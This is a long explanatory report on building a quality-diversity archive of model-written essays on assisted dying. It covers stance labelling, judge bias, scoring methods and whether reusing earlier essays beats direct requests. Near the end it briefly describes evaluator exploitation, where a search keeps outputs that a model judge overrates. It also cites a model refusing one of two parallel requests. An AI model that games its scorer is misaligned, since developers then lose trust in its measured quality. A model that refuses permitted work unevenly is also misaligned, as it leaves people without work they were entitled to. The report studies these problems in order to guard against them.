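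Some disagreements are mistakes, as when a tired reader misses the word "unless". Some come from vague categories, and a clearer definition can settle them. Others arise because the text supports two readings. If an essay says that assisted dying should wait until every patient has good palliative care, one reader might call this conditional support and another opposition, because the condition may never be met.

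For such essays, a majority vote throws away useful information. A developer could instead record the full split, such as six readers choosing "conditional" and four choosing "against", and check whether the judge is also uncertain. For the archive, having the model rewrite the essay until most readers agree on its position is safer. Otherwise, people comparing answers from the pool would face the same ambiguity, and their choices would be hard to interpret.

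The annotators in these studies were mostly researchers, colleagues or students, and none of the studies appears to have chosen them for holding the views in question. This matters because an essay can clearly oppose assisted dying and still misrepresent the people who oppose it, for example by giving only religious reasons when many opponents have secular ones.

The strongest argument for asking people who hold a view is that they know which reasons persuade them. A developer could mix model-written essays defending the view with essays by people who hold it, then ask others who hold it to pick out the imitations. If they can't tell the essays apart, the model has probably stated their view fairly. The economist Bryan Caplan has proposed a similar test for people, which he calls the ideological Turing test.

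But people who hold the same view don't always hold it for the same reasons. A Catholic bishop and a secular disability activist may both oppose legalisation and reject each other's arguments. Supporters of a position may also reject an accurate statement of it because it admits a weakness, or approve a flattering one that few of them would make. It therefore makes sense to have readers with mixed views label the stance, and to have several different kinds of people who hold the view judge whether the essay states it fairly. Their verdict should carry great weight, but one person's objection shouldn't be enough to remove an essay.

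### Checking the judge

The most reliable check for a single question is to have someone read every elite, which takes a few hours for a grid of 24 cells. With 1,000 questions there could be 24,000 elites, so the developer would have to sample. The sample should contain the same number of essays from each cell, because otherwise the cells with few essays, where errors do the most harm, would hardly appear in it.

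Checking even five essays per cell can expose a serious problem. If only 25% of the essays filed in a cell belong there, the chance that all five do is about one in a thousand. Five correct essays are much weaker evidence that the judge is reliable, since that result is still plausible if only 55% of the cell's essays belong there. The audit should also cover rejected answers, because an essay that the judge wrongly puts in a crowded cell will often lose to the elite there and never appear in the final archive.

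Using several judges reduces errors only if the judges make different errors. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. In practice, judges share weaknesses. Chetvergov and colleagues found eight confusions that recurred across models, and errors were about as similar between models from different families as between models from the same family. Choosing judges from different companies may therefore protect less than expected, including when a search starts producing essays that one of them misjudges. Disagreement between judges is still a good reason to send an essay to a human reader.

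The judge should also be allowed to answer "unclear" instead of guessing. This label must be separate from "conditional", "undecided" and "presents both sides", which describe real positions or kinds of answer. The tweet results suggest that a model may overuse such a label when a stance is indirect. A developer can set unclear essays aside for people to read, and count them separately for each side. If the judge labels far more essays against assisted dying "unclear" than essays for it, the archive will lose opposing arguments even if all the judge's other labels are correct.

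## Scoring the quality of an answer to a question people disagree on

A new essay replaces its cell's elite only if it has a higher quality score. For a mathematics problem, quality can simply mean a correct answer. Assisted dying has no agreed answer to check against, so a judge comparing two essays may be biased towards one side's conclusion. Quality therefore has to be defined so that the best essay against legalisation can score as highly as the best essay for it.

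Models that sound neutral in conversation are often less neutral as judges. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected yes-or-no questions that divide people, from moral dilemmas and public controversies to matters of taste. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, first answered the questions and could call any of them debatable. Each model then judged pairs of short essays, one for each side, written by another copy of the same model. In general, the models took sides least often when answering and most often when comparing two essays, although they could declare a tie. Some of these choices may have been fair, because one essay can be better argued than the other, and newer models may behave differently. But a developer can't assume that a model that declines to give an opinion on assisted dying will judge essays about it neutrally.

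### Criteria that apply to every stance

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) proposed in *DebateQA* that a good answer to a debatable question should cover diverse perspectives and acknowledge the dispute. Those criteria suit a chatbot's single reply, but in an archive they would penalise every essay that argues for one side and reward only balanced surveys.

A one-sided essay can still be accurate, well reasoned, relevant and fair to its opponents, and people who hold the view it defends can accept it as a statement of their position. A judge's own leanings can affect how each of these qualities is scored.

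Accuracy seems the criterion least prone to political bias, because a false statistic is false whichever side uses it. A judge often has to decide which sources to believe, though, and that decision can be biased. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites research in which models rated left-leaning news outlets as more credible and objective than right-leaning ones. A judge with this bias could mark down a true claim because of who reported it. It is safer to have the judge list an essay's factual claims and check each one against a fixed set of documents, though the choice of documents can also introduce bias.

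For reasoning, the judge should check whether the conclusion follows from the essay's own premises, including its values. Radharapu and colleagues noticed that their judges often used utilitarian reasoning about moral dilemmas, for example favouring whatever saved more lives. Such a judge may wrongly see a gap in the reasoning of an essay that calls killing wrong whatever the consequences. Naming the cell's value in the prompt and instructing the judge to assume it can reduce this risk. Judges may also have less expected biases. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), a model judge rated arguments as clearer and better supported when they contradicted the prior beliefs of the models that wrote them.

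An essay is relevant if it addresses the proposition and emphasises the value assigned to its cell. Even when scoring relevance, a judge might treat a religious argument as irrelevant to a debate about legislation.

When scoring how fairly an essay treats opponents, the judge should deduct marks for misrepresenting them but give none for conceding points to them. If the judge rewarded concessions, a hesitant essay would beat a firm one, and people who think a practice is gravely wrong seldom write hesitant essays about it. An essay would lose marks for accusing supporters of legalisation of wanting to save money on care, but not for failing to mention them.

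The ideological Turing test is based on acceptance by people who hold the view. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) also sets this test as a standard for the company's own model. A model can't easily replace those people as judges. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models reflect the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that prompting them to adopt a group's preferences is not enough to fix this. It is therefore best to have human readers judge the final elites on this criterion.

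A developer can test whether the judge applies the first four criteria evenly by planting the same fault in essays on both sides. For example, the developer could add one invented statistic to each of 20 essays for legalisation and 20 against, then measure how far the accuracy scores fall. If they fall by one point on one side and three on the other, the judge is being stricter with one side. The same test works with an invalid inference, an irrelevant paragraph or a caricature of the other side.

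### Three ways to decide which answer wins

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* scored quality much as it scored sentiment, from the probabilities a judge model gives to two opposed words. The developer puts the essay into a prompt that ends with a question such as "Is this a well-argued essay against assisted dying?" and converts the probabilities of "yes" and "no" into log odds, so a 90% chance of "yes" scores 2.2 and a 99% chance scores 4.6. This takes one call, and ties are rare. But the score measures the judge model's confidence that the essay is good rather than how good it is, so a conventional essay might get 99.9% and a brilliant but unusual one 98%. Some companies also withhold these probabilities. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* mentions this problem with GPT-5, which had to write out its verdicts instead.

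A rating from 1 to 10 is easier to read. The judge reads the essay and the criteria, then writes a number. But whole-number ratings often tie, and because the scale stops at 10, nothing can replace an elite rated 10 under the strict rule. Judges may also use only part of the scale. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) checks for this by comparing the spread of a model's scores with the spread of human scores.

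In pairwise comparison, the judge reads the new essay beside the current elite and picks the better one. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this method for two reasons. First, earlier research had found that models agree with people more closely when they compare two answers than when they grade one. The researchers expect this to matter especially in a search, which can exploit a scorer's flaws. Second, comparison has no maximum score, so the archive can keep improving even after every elite would have earned full marks.

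The order in which the judge reads the essays can affect the result. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had older models from four open families compare the same answers in both orders. The judge picked a different winner when the order changed in 55.4% of pairs. Random choices would change the winner only half the time, so the order itself was influencing the judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found almost no such effect in five other models, but that test used pairs of identical answers, for which a tie is the obvious verdict.

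The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and treat conflicting verdicts as a tie, which leaves the elite in place. With judges as unstable as those Awuni and colleagues tested, more than half of all comparisons would change nothing. Samvelyan and colleagues swap the order and also take a majority vote over several evaluations. Voting reduces random variation, but it can't remove a preference the judge shows every time.

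Better prompts help too. Soumik combined order swapping with step-by-step reasoning and separate scores for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points, to 69.5%.

A series of comparisons can't produce a QD score, and the results can form a cycle in which essay A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A sensible compromise is to use comparisons to decide which essay stays and ratings only for reporting. Samvelyan and colleagues did something similar, using a numerical score to choose which cells to work on but not which prompt to keep.

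### How much of a judge's lean survives inside a cell

Radharapu and colleagues found their judges least neutral in pairwise comparison, which might seem to rule the method out. But they compared essays on opposite sides. Within a cell, both essays reach the same conclusion, so the judge can't prefer one for its stance. A simple model shows what this removes. Suppose the judge's score for essay x is

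$$s(x) = q(x) + b + c\,m(x)$$

where q is the essay's real quality, b is a bonus or penalty that every essay in the cell gets for its stance, m is how congenial this version of the view is to the judge, and c is how much that counts. For two essays x and y in one cell,

$$s(x) - s(y) = q(x) - q(y) + c\,[\,m(x) - m(y)\,]$$

The stance bonus b cancels when two essays take the same stance, but the judge's preference for a version closer to its own view remains. Suppose an essay of quality 8 argues that ending a life on purpose is wrong even when the patient asks for it. Another, of quality 7, opposes legalisation on the same ground but spends half its length praising the case for autonomy. If a judge that favours legalisation adds 1.5 points for that praise, the second essay wins by 8.5 to 8. After hundreds of such contests, the cells for essays against legalisation could contain only the mildest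 forms of opposition. Every essay would be labelled correctly and every cell would be filled, but many opponents would not recognise their own view in any of them.

The stance bonus affects selection again when a developer applies one minimum score to the whole archive, for instance to choose essays for training. Suppose the judge adds a point to essays for legalisation and subtracts one from essays against it. A minimum of 7 then admits supporting essays with a real quality of 6, but opposing essays need a real quality of 8. A developer could instead set each cell's minimum from the scores the judge gives to good human essays with the same stance, or rely on pass-or-fail checks such as the absence of false claims.

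Which way a judge will lean on a given question is hard to predict. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) reports that 66 models' answers to a Swiss questionnaire on 75 policies were closest to those of left-wing politicians. On actual referendums, the models agreed most with centrist parties. Two of them voted no 83% to 94% of the time, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. A judge with that tendency might favour existing law, which in England and Wales would help essays against assisted dying.

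Judges may also score a balanced answer as leaning to one side. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three judges scored sample responses on a scale where positive numbers meant left-leaning. They gave the left-leaning sample 50.1 on average, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5. There was only one balanced sample, though, and it may itself have leaned slightly left.

Adding judges helps on some questions but not on others. *MillStone* (2025) asked models for their positions on controversial issues and found them nearly unanimous on 24% of the issues, where a panel of those models would probably lean the same way. On 12 other issues, the gap between the most and least favourable models exceeded 80 percentage points, so a mixed panel could offset each model's lean.

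Information about the author can also change a verdict. The University of Zurich's *New Publication* reports that, in a study with 192,000 assessments of statements on sensitive topics, four models largely agreed when they didn't know who had written a statement, but that the author's nationality could bias their reasoning. By contrast, *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests models on international conflicts, found that hiding the countries' names had only a minor effect on its judges' scores. A developer can remove an author's name, but can't easily remove the identity of a narrator who argues as a Catholic nurse or a disabled patient.

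### Length, formatting and familiar prose

Two essays in the same cell share a stance but may differ greatly in style, so a judge's stylistic bias could decide more comparisons than its political bias. Soumik gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, one with headings and bullet points and one in plain prose. The bias score, the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one, ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a sample of these pairs, two human readers chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

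Preferences about length varied more. On the same kind of scale, Llama 3.3 favoured longer answers by 0.44, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones, at −0.12. These models are no longer current, but it is easy to guard against such preferences by giving every essay in an archive the same format and a similar length.

Informal language is harder to standardise because it may be part of the tone a cell calls for. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a Llama model marked essays down by an average of 1.9 points out of 10 for informal wording and 1.35 for phrasing typical of non-native speakers. With a tone axis, informal essays would not compete with formal ones, but the penalty could still put them below a minimum score.

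Judges also favour text from their own model family. Awuni and colleagues found that answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from judges in other families. Same-family text was about twice as predictable to the judge, token by token, and adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%. *QD-Rec* avoided the problem by pairing a GPT judge with Claude models as writers. However, a judge that scores predictable text higher might also undervalue an unusual argument from any writer, and using a judge from another family would not help.

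### The even-handedness tests of Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in their models' answers. Anthropic's test asks a model to do the same task for opposing sides, such as arguing for a Republican health policy and then a Democratic one. It contains 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair had similar depth, engagement and evidence. The scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The test also measured refusals and how often answers acknowledged opposing views.

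GPT-5 also graded the pairs and agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of them, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. The models are consistent with each other, but they could be making the same mistakes. Their largest disagreement was over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex, or in which one side's case was clearly less persuasive.

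OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models on about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Among the older models, o3 had the worst average, 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly charged liberal questions made the models less objective than charged conservative ones did.

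Anthropic's design is more useful for an archive because a judge can check whether two elites that differ in stance but match in value and tone are equally well argued. OpenAI's test grades one answer at a time and does not penalize one-sided coverage if the user asked for it. Nearly every essay in an archive is written to such a request, so the test would reveal little about whether the archive treats the two sides equally.

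A paired test can still miss differences in framing. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's test on newer models. GPT-5.5 scored 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91% and Grok 4.3 53%. They also built a test with 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism, that scores framing separately from helpfulness. GPT-5.5 scored 76.3% on helpfulness but only 38.0% on consistent framing, which means avoiding problems such as selective caveats and unequal demands for proof. Both scores are needed because a model can make its framing consistent by hedging everything. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, framing improved but helpfulness fell at about the same rate.

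Human readers are a useful check on these automatic graders. Harrison (2025) reports a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived models' answers on contentious topics as left-leaning.

### Which answers to leave out

The developer needs a separate exclusion rule, because an essay with a low score can still fill an empty cell. The clearest case for exclusion is an essay that depends on a false claim, such as one that opposes the assisted dying bill on the ground that it would let doctors end patients' lives without their consent. Excluding this essay doesn't exclude opposition to the bill, because another essay can argue that a later law might go that far. If an essay's argument still works once the error is corrected, the model can rewrite the essay instead.

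Hateful essays, such as one claiming that disabled people are a burden and ought to choose death, are usually easy to recognise. But the rule against them should not cover every view that offends someone. An essay proposing assisted dying for people with incurable but not terminal conditions may alarm many disabled readers, yet people hold that position for serious reasons.

The hardest cases are views that some people consider outside reasonable disagreement. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about whether a question is open, citing the question of whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures. Relying on reputable sources doesn't settle such cases. Xu and colleagues took their material from trusted web domains such as .edu and .gov, and three annotators checked that each answer matched its documents and addressed the question. They removed 767 answers. Yet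 the diagram of this process includes the view that extraterrestrials make crop circles. A reliable page may describe a belief only to reject it, and neither check covered whether the answer was true.

OpenAI tests for balance where there are "multiple, legitimate viewpoints", and in practice the developer usually decides which viewpoints are legitimate. According to *Intellectual freedom by design*, OpenAI has held feedback sessions with civil society groups across the political spectrum. Governments also apply pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its work on neutrality while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". Phan and colleagues suggest that developers could base a model's political preferences on those of a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected people deliberate and make recommendations. An assembly could also write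 general exclusion rules, though it could not review thousands of essays.

One objection to such an archive is that it creates false balance. Each cell holds one elite, whether half the public shares its view or one person in a hundred does, so readers may think that all the views are equally common or equally well supported. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of political neutrality, says a neutral article should present significant views in proportion and not exaggerate fringe ones. The reply is that the archive is a collection of answers, not a measure of public opinion. A developer can show survey figures beside the essays or use them as weights in training. A value isn't mistaken just because few people hold it. This reply works for disagreements about values but not for positions that depend on denying well-established facts. The developer should leave those out.

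The opposite objection is that whoever writes the exclusion rule can remove views they dislike by calling them false or hateful. This is a real risk, but having no rule doesn't avoid it, because models already refuse some requests. In an example from Phan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a parallel attack on Islam and offered a narrower critique instead. Such a refusal could leave a cell in the archive empty without anyone having decided to exclude that view. People can at least challenge a written rule. The developer can publish it, keep every excluded essay with the reason for its exclusion, and let people who hold the view appeal. If the rule removes every essay from a cell, the archive should mark the cell as excluded so that nobody mistakes a forbidden view for one that the search failed to find.

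## Writing new answers from old ones, and whether this helps

Even a fair judge can only keep essays that the model has written. Whether an archive contains a good religious argument for assisted dying therefore depends on mutation, the step in which the model writes a new answer from stored ones. A developer could instead have the model write every answer from scratch, so the case for an archive rests partly on showing that reusing old answers works better.

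### Four ways to reuse an answer

The simplest way to write a new answer is to show the model some stored answers and let it continue the series. For its opinion and story tasks, *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* put three stored texts in the prompt, each introduced as a random example of the kind of text wanted, and the model wrote a fourth. On assisted dying, the three might come from a doctor who supports a new law, a disabled campaigner who opposes it and a nurse who would accept it with a court's approval. The model might continue with a hospice volunteer who has doubts. This works even with a base model that can't follow instructions, but the prompt doesn't determine which view comes next. A slower variant takes the three examples that led to an existing answer and replaces one of them.

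A model that follows instructions can rewrite a single parent answer. In the paper's poetry task, GPT-4 had to write a new poem inspired by the parent, in a different genre and tone that the prompt didn't specify. Given an analytic essay that opposes assisted dying because doctors can't detect pressure from relatives, a model might return a daughter's account of how her brothers talked about the cost of care.

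The developer can also name the cell that the rewrite should fit. If the cell calls for a compassionate tone, conditional support, and relief of suffering as the reason, the model might rewrite the same parent to describe a patient in unbearable pain and argue that a doctor may help her die only after an official has interviewed her alone.

Combining several parent answers can produce a position that appears in none of them. For example, one essay might support legalising assisted dying because competent adults can already refuse treatment, and another might oppose it because ill people feel like a burden. A model given both could generate an essay arguing that a request to die should be respected only once the patient has been offered good care at home.

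Lim, Flageat and Cully (2024), in *Large Language Models as In-context AI Generators for Quality-Diversity*, put many stored solutions into one prompt, each with its score and descriptor. They asked the model to complete a new entry with a chosen descriptor and a score about 20% above the best one shown. More examples gave better results, and leaving out the descriptors made them worse. Results were most consistent when the examples closest to the target came last. But the tasks were mathematical functions and simulated robots, so the model was completing patterns in lists of whole numbers. For essays, labelling each example with its cell may be worth copying, but a target 20% above a 9 out of 10 would be off the scale.

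*DEI* (2026) argues for using several models to write the variations, because each model has habits from its training. For example, it notes that instruction-tuned models tend to hedge, which would be a problem in any cell that needs firm opposition. The gain for essays may be modest, because Jiang and colleagues found that different companies' models give similar answers.

### Stepping stones

A *stepping stone* is a stored answer that helps the search reach a better answer somewhere else. Suppose the archive holds an essay against legalisation, arguing that relatives can pressure a patient in private. A rewrite for the conditional row might propose that an independent official interview every patient alone. A further rewrite could support legalisation outright, arguing that frail patients would be safer under a law with such interviews than they are now, when nobody asks who influenced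 a decision to stop treatment. That essay belongs in the cell for supporting legalisation to protect vulnerable people, which was empty in the earlier example archive. A model might have found this argument if asked directly, but here the earlier essays supplied most of it.

Samvelyan and colleagues tested the idea by searching for trivia questions that a small Llama 2 model answers wrongly and a larger one answers better. The questions varied in topic, length and question word, such as "who" or "when". A successful question scored 1. An unsuccessful one could still enter an empty cell with a score of 0.1, but only as material for later questions. When the search reused old questions, the average score was 0.91 and coverage was 97%. When it wrote every question from scratch, the figures were 0.79 and 90%, and many of the empty cells were for short questions. Because the only possible scores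 were 1 and 0.1, these averages imply that about 90% of the stored questions succeeded with reuse and about 77% without it.

In the paper's main experiments, on safety testing, the full search also beat a version that rewrote each item only within its own cell. Both results support the idea that stepping stones help, although the models are old and the tasks differ from essay writing. The small model either answers a trivia question correctly or doesn't, whereas a first attempt at an essay is usually passable.

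A drawback of reuse is that new answers can inherit their parents' subject and wording along with their good ideas. The poetry search began with a three-line poem about green fields in the rain. In one chain of rewrites by GPT-3.5 Turbo, many poems began with almost the same line about emerald fields. GPT-4 varied the wording more but often kept the fields and the rain. Someone revising their own poem may want this continuity, as Bradley and colleagues suggest, but it could make a response pool repetitive, with twenty essays about the same dying woman, for example.

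Arguments can carry over in a similar way. If a model turns an essay for legalisation into one against it, the new essay may only rebut the original's points, for example by saying that autonomy has limits. Many opponents would start from a different point, such as a doctor's duty not to kill. A search on a contested question should therefore start with separately written essays for each stance, preferably by people who hold that view.

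### Choosing the cell before writing

Samvelyan and colleagues' search picks a target cell, and the model then changes the parent one feature at a time. An analytic essay for legalisation based on autonomy would need three rewrites to become a compassionate essay against it based on protecting the vulnerable. The instructions stay simple, but the number of model calls grows with the number of axes.

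One rule for favouring weak cells gives cell z the probability

$$p(z) \;\propto\; e^{-f(z)/t}$$

where f(z) is the score of the cell's elite, between 0 and 1, and t controls how strong the preference is. At t = 0.1, the value used in these experiments, a cell whose elite scores 0.6 is chosen about 20 times as often as one whose elite scores 0.9. This saves the search from polishing essays that are already good, but it could waste most of a budget on cells that can't be filled. Suppose 20 cells in the assisted-dying grid have elites scoring 0.8 and the other four are empty. If an empty cell counts as zero, those four would receive over 99% of the attempts. A developer who uses such a rule should limit the number of attempts per cell.

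A further step rejects any new item that shares too many word sequences with its parent. In the safety experiments, this removed about 24% of new items. It made the wording much more varied, lowering a standard measure of overlap within the archive from 0.79 to 0.42, while the success rate fell only from 99% to 92%. But a model can reword every sentence of an essay and keep its argument, and this filter would not reject the result.

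The main drawback of choosing the cell first, as noted earlier, is that an unchecked label records only what the model was asked to write. High coverage is then weak evidence of variety, because the archive can be full as soon as the model has attempted every cell. When Bradley and colleagues had GPT-4 classify poems it had written for requested genres and tones, the results did not always match the requests. Some of the intended limericks ran to several verses with religious imagery, and GPT-4 classified them as hymns.

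Checking takes one more call to the judge and is much more reliable when the prompt has named the cell. In the earlier example of a rare cell, only about 25% of the accepted essays were correct. Now suppose the model follows the instruction 80% of the time, and the judge again recognises 80% of the right essays and wrongly accepts 5% of the others. The judge then accepts 64% of all candidates correctly and 1% wrongly, so over 98% of the accepted essays belong in the cell. Failed attempts will often be near misses, which are harder to spot, but even if the judge wrongly accepted 30% of them, about 91% of the accepted essays would belong in the cell. An essay that fails the check may still be good, and the developer can file it in the cell where the judge places it.

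### The 2023 experiments on opinions and stories

Each opinion on plant-based food in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* was at most 50 tokens long, or about two sentences. A model with 13 billion parameters, small by today's standards, wrote these opinions and the stories about a spy and a politician, which varied in genre, ending or both. Each method had five runs of 2,000 steps, although the appendix lists 5,000 steps for archives with two axes.

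The archive search and the four simpler methods all started from the same three handwritten examples. One simpler method kept those examples fixed in the prompt, and another shuffled their order each time. A third added every new text to a growing pool and drew examples from it. The fourth kept only the 100 highest-scoring texts in its pool. The archive search had the highest machine-rated QD score on every task. Keeping only the highest-scoring texts did no better overall than the fixed prompt, and its later texts tended to repeat the same phrases.

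The researchers also tried a form of novelty search that measured novelty by the judge's descriptors. Its threshold rose by 5% after three acceptances in a row and fell by 5% after 21 rejections in a row, so it could adapt within a short run. This version usually beat the methods that did not aim for variety. On stories that varied in both genre and ending, adding a minimum quality of 0.8 brought it close to the archive search by the end, though its results differed more from run to run. This minimum did not help on the other tasks.

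The judge's quality scores for opinions need careful interpretation. Bradley and colleagues prompted it to check only whether a text was about someone's liking for plant-based food and their reasons, so a dull or repetitive opinion could get full marks. They also suspect that some texts scored well because of weaknesses in the judge.

The results from human readers were much less favourable. The annotators who checked the judge's labels also rated five texts per method and task on a scale of 1 to 5. The human QD score is the sum of the average ratings in the annotators' three categories, such as positive, negative and neutral, divided by 15. A score of 1 means that all three categories were present and every text was rated 5. Each cell below gives the human QD score and then the average rating. The last column averages the three tasks.

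| Method | Opinions | Stories by genre | Stories by ending | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples | 1.000 / 5.0 | 0.650 / 3.4 | 0.650 / 4.0 | 0.767 / 4.13 |
| Shuffled examples | 0.728 / 3.6 | 0.861 / 4.3 | 0.500 / 2.6 | 0.696 / 3.50 |
| Growing pool | 0.600 / 3.6 | 0.683 / 3.4 | 0.533 / 2.9 | 0.606 / 3.30 |
| Best 100 texts | 0.750 / 3.8 | 0.600 / 2.9 | 0.600 / 3.9 | 0.650 / 3.53 |
| Archive search | 0.617 / 3.2 | 0.767 / 3.7 | 0.933 / 4.8 | 0.772 / 3.90 |

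On average, the search and the fixed prompt scored about the same (0.772 and 0.767), but people rated the fixed prompt's texts higher. Results also differed clearly between tasks. The search did very well on story endings, but on opinions, the task most like a contested question, its texts had the lowest average rating of the five methods. Several of these texts repeated phrases, such as one about preferring scrambled eggs.

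With five texts per method, these differences are very uncertain. Just shuffling the examples lowered the score on opinions by 0.27 and raised it on story genre by 0.21, far more than the 0.005 gap between the two leading averages. The fixed prompt's perfect score on opinions may also be partly due to its handwritten examples, because the model sometimes copied whole passages from them. The study therefore can't show that the fixed prompt is better for opinions. But it also doesn't support the claim that people would prefer the archive's opinions, even though the judge's scores suggested a clear win for the archive.

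When the search started without handwritten examples, its average human QD score also fell, from 0.772 to 0.383, and some of the opinions contained phrases from the prompt. Current models can write a usable first essay from an instruction alone, so this weakness probably no longer applies.

### The poetry test, and simply asking

The poetry task used GPT-4 and a grid of 25 cells, one for each combination of five genres and five tones. Each method produced 200 poems per run, and GPT-4 rated each poem from 1 to 10, so the highest possible QD score was 250. Asking for an excellent poem without specifying a genre or tone gave an average QD score of 76. Rewriting the same starting poem every time gave 99, and rewriting poems from the growing archive gave 130. So reusing earlier poems helped when the prompt didn't name a genre and tone. But at 8 or 9 points per poem, a score of 130 means only about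 15 cells were filled, and in some runs the search found no limericks.

When the search told GPT-4 which genre and tone to aim for, it could fill the whole grid. Direct requests for a particular genre and tone, such as a dark sonnet, could also fill it without a parent poem, and the two methods had similar QD scores. In a test with a version of GPT-4 from three months earlier, the guided search had left three cells empty and direct requests had left more. A small improvement in the model was apparently enough to remove the advantage of reusing earlier poems.

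This is the most important result for the assisted-dying grid, because each of its 24 cells can be named in a prompt. A fair test therefore compares the archive with direct requests, one or more per cell, with the judge keeping the best reply. An unguided prompt is too weak a baseline. Newer sampling methods that ask for several different answers at once strengthen the baseline further.

Twenty direct requests for an analytic essay against legalisation might all return the same argument, a weakness that the poetry scores don't measure. A small coding experiment in the same paper suggests that rewriting can help. Bradley and colleagues asked GPT-4 to solve one sorting problem 100 times, and 95 of the programs used bubble sort. When the search prompted GPT-4 for a different approach from the parent program's, 53 of 100 programs used another method. The axes were efficiency and readability,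 so this variety appeared without anyone naming the sorting methods. Both sets filled six of nine cells and had close QD scores, 47 and 43. This was only one problem, and a developer could have listed the sorting methods in the prompt. But nobody can list every argument about assisted dying beforehand, so asking for a reason that the parent lacks may be the best way to reuse old answers on contested questions.

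### Whether reuse is worth its cost

Rewriting may also improve quality within a named category. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) evolved instructions for how a model should argue in a debate. They sorted the instructions into seven categories, including rationality, authority and emotional appeal. After each tournament, they generally dropped the weaker half of each category and had a model write variations on the rest. For comparison, a model wrote the same number of instructions from fixed examples, without reusing its own output.

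Reedi and colleagues report that evolution outperformed earlier simple methods that don't retrain the model, while keeping a rich variety of strategies. Because new instructions stayed in their parents' category, these gains can't come from stepping stones between categories. They suggest that repeated selection and revision can improve argument. But the debates were about reading-comprehension questions with correct answers, and winning meant persuading a model judge, not writing an accurate essay that is fair to opponents.

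Methods that make the same number of attempts can still use different numbers of tokens. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, analysed 600 runs of three systems that evolve computer programs. An evolved program took about six times as many tokens as one written from scratch, mainly because the prompt contained earlier programs. When both approaches had the same number of tokens, evolution led by 5% or less in 11 of 15 comparisons and was slightly behind in one. In the other three, all on one geometry problem, it led by 23% to 28%. Evolution's results were still improving when the comparison ended, so a larger token budget might favour it more.

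Token use is a weaker objection for essays. Suppose an essay has 800 tokens and the instructions have 200. Writing from scratch uses 1,000 tokens, rewriting one parent uses 1,800 (1.8 times as many), and showing three examples uses 3,400 (3.4 times as many). Both ratios are well below six, and judging uses the same number of tokens in every case.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared an elaborate evolutionary system with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, giving each a budget of $20. Having the model write each program independently matched or beat the elaborate system on four problems. Showing the model a random selection of its earlier working programs did so on six, so earlier attempts can be useful as examples even when the search doesn't favour the better ones. In a separate test, the elaborate system found a known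 record in all three runs when its prompt contained expert hints, but in only one of three without them. For an essay, the equivalent would be a list of arguments that people have made, and supplying one may help more than improving the search.

Evolution does far better than independent attempts on some tasks. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, a model designed what a learning agent observes and is rewarded for. On two grid-world tasks, designs written independently succeeded 2.1% and 0.8% of the time on average, while evolved designs reached 97% and 76%. Even the best of 30 independent designs fell far short. First attempts at these tasks nearly always fail, so feedback from earlier attempts is essential. A model asked for an essay on one side of a question usually succeeds on the first try, so gains this large are unlikely for most cells.

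For the assisted-dying grid, a developer could start by requesting each cell directly 20 times, which takes 480 essays. Rewriting is worth trying next in cells that are still empty or weak, and in those where all 20 essays make the same argument. A second batch of direct requests should get the same number of tokens as the rewriting. Otherwise the developer can't tell whether an improvement came from reusing old essays or from writing more of them. Readers should compare the results without knowing which method produced them.

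## How the search exploits the models that score it

A judge's scores can keep rising during a search while human readers notice no improvement. *Evaluator exploitation* happens when a search finds answers that a judge scores highly, or places in the wanted cell, although people would not rate or place them that way. Neither the developer nor the model has to intend this, because the loop keeps whatever scores best, including answers the judge has scored or placed wrongly.

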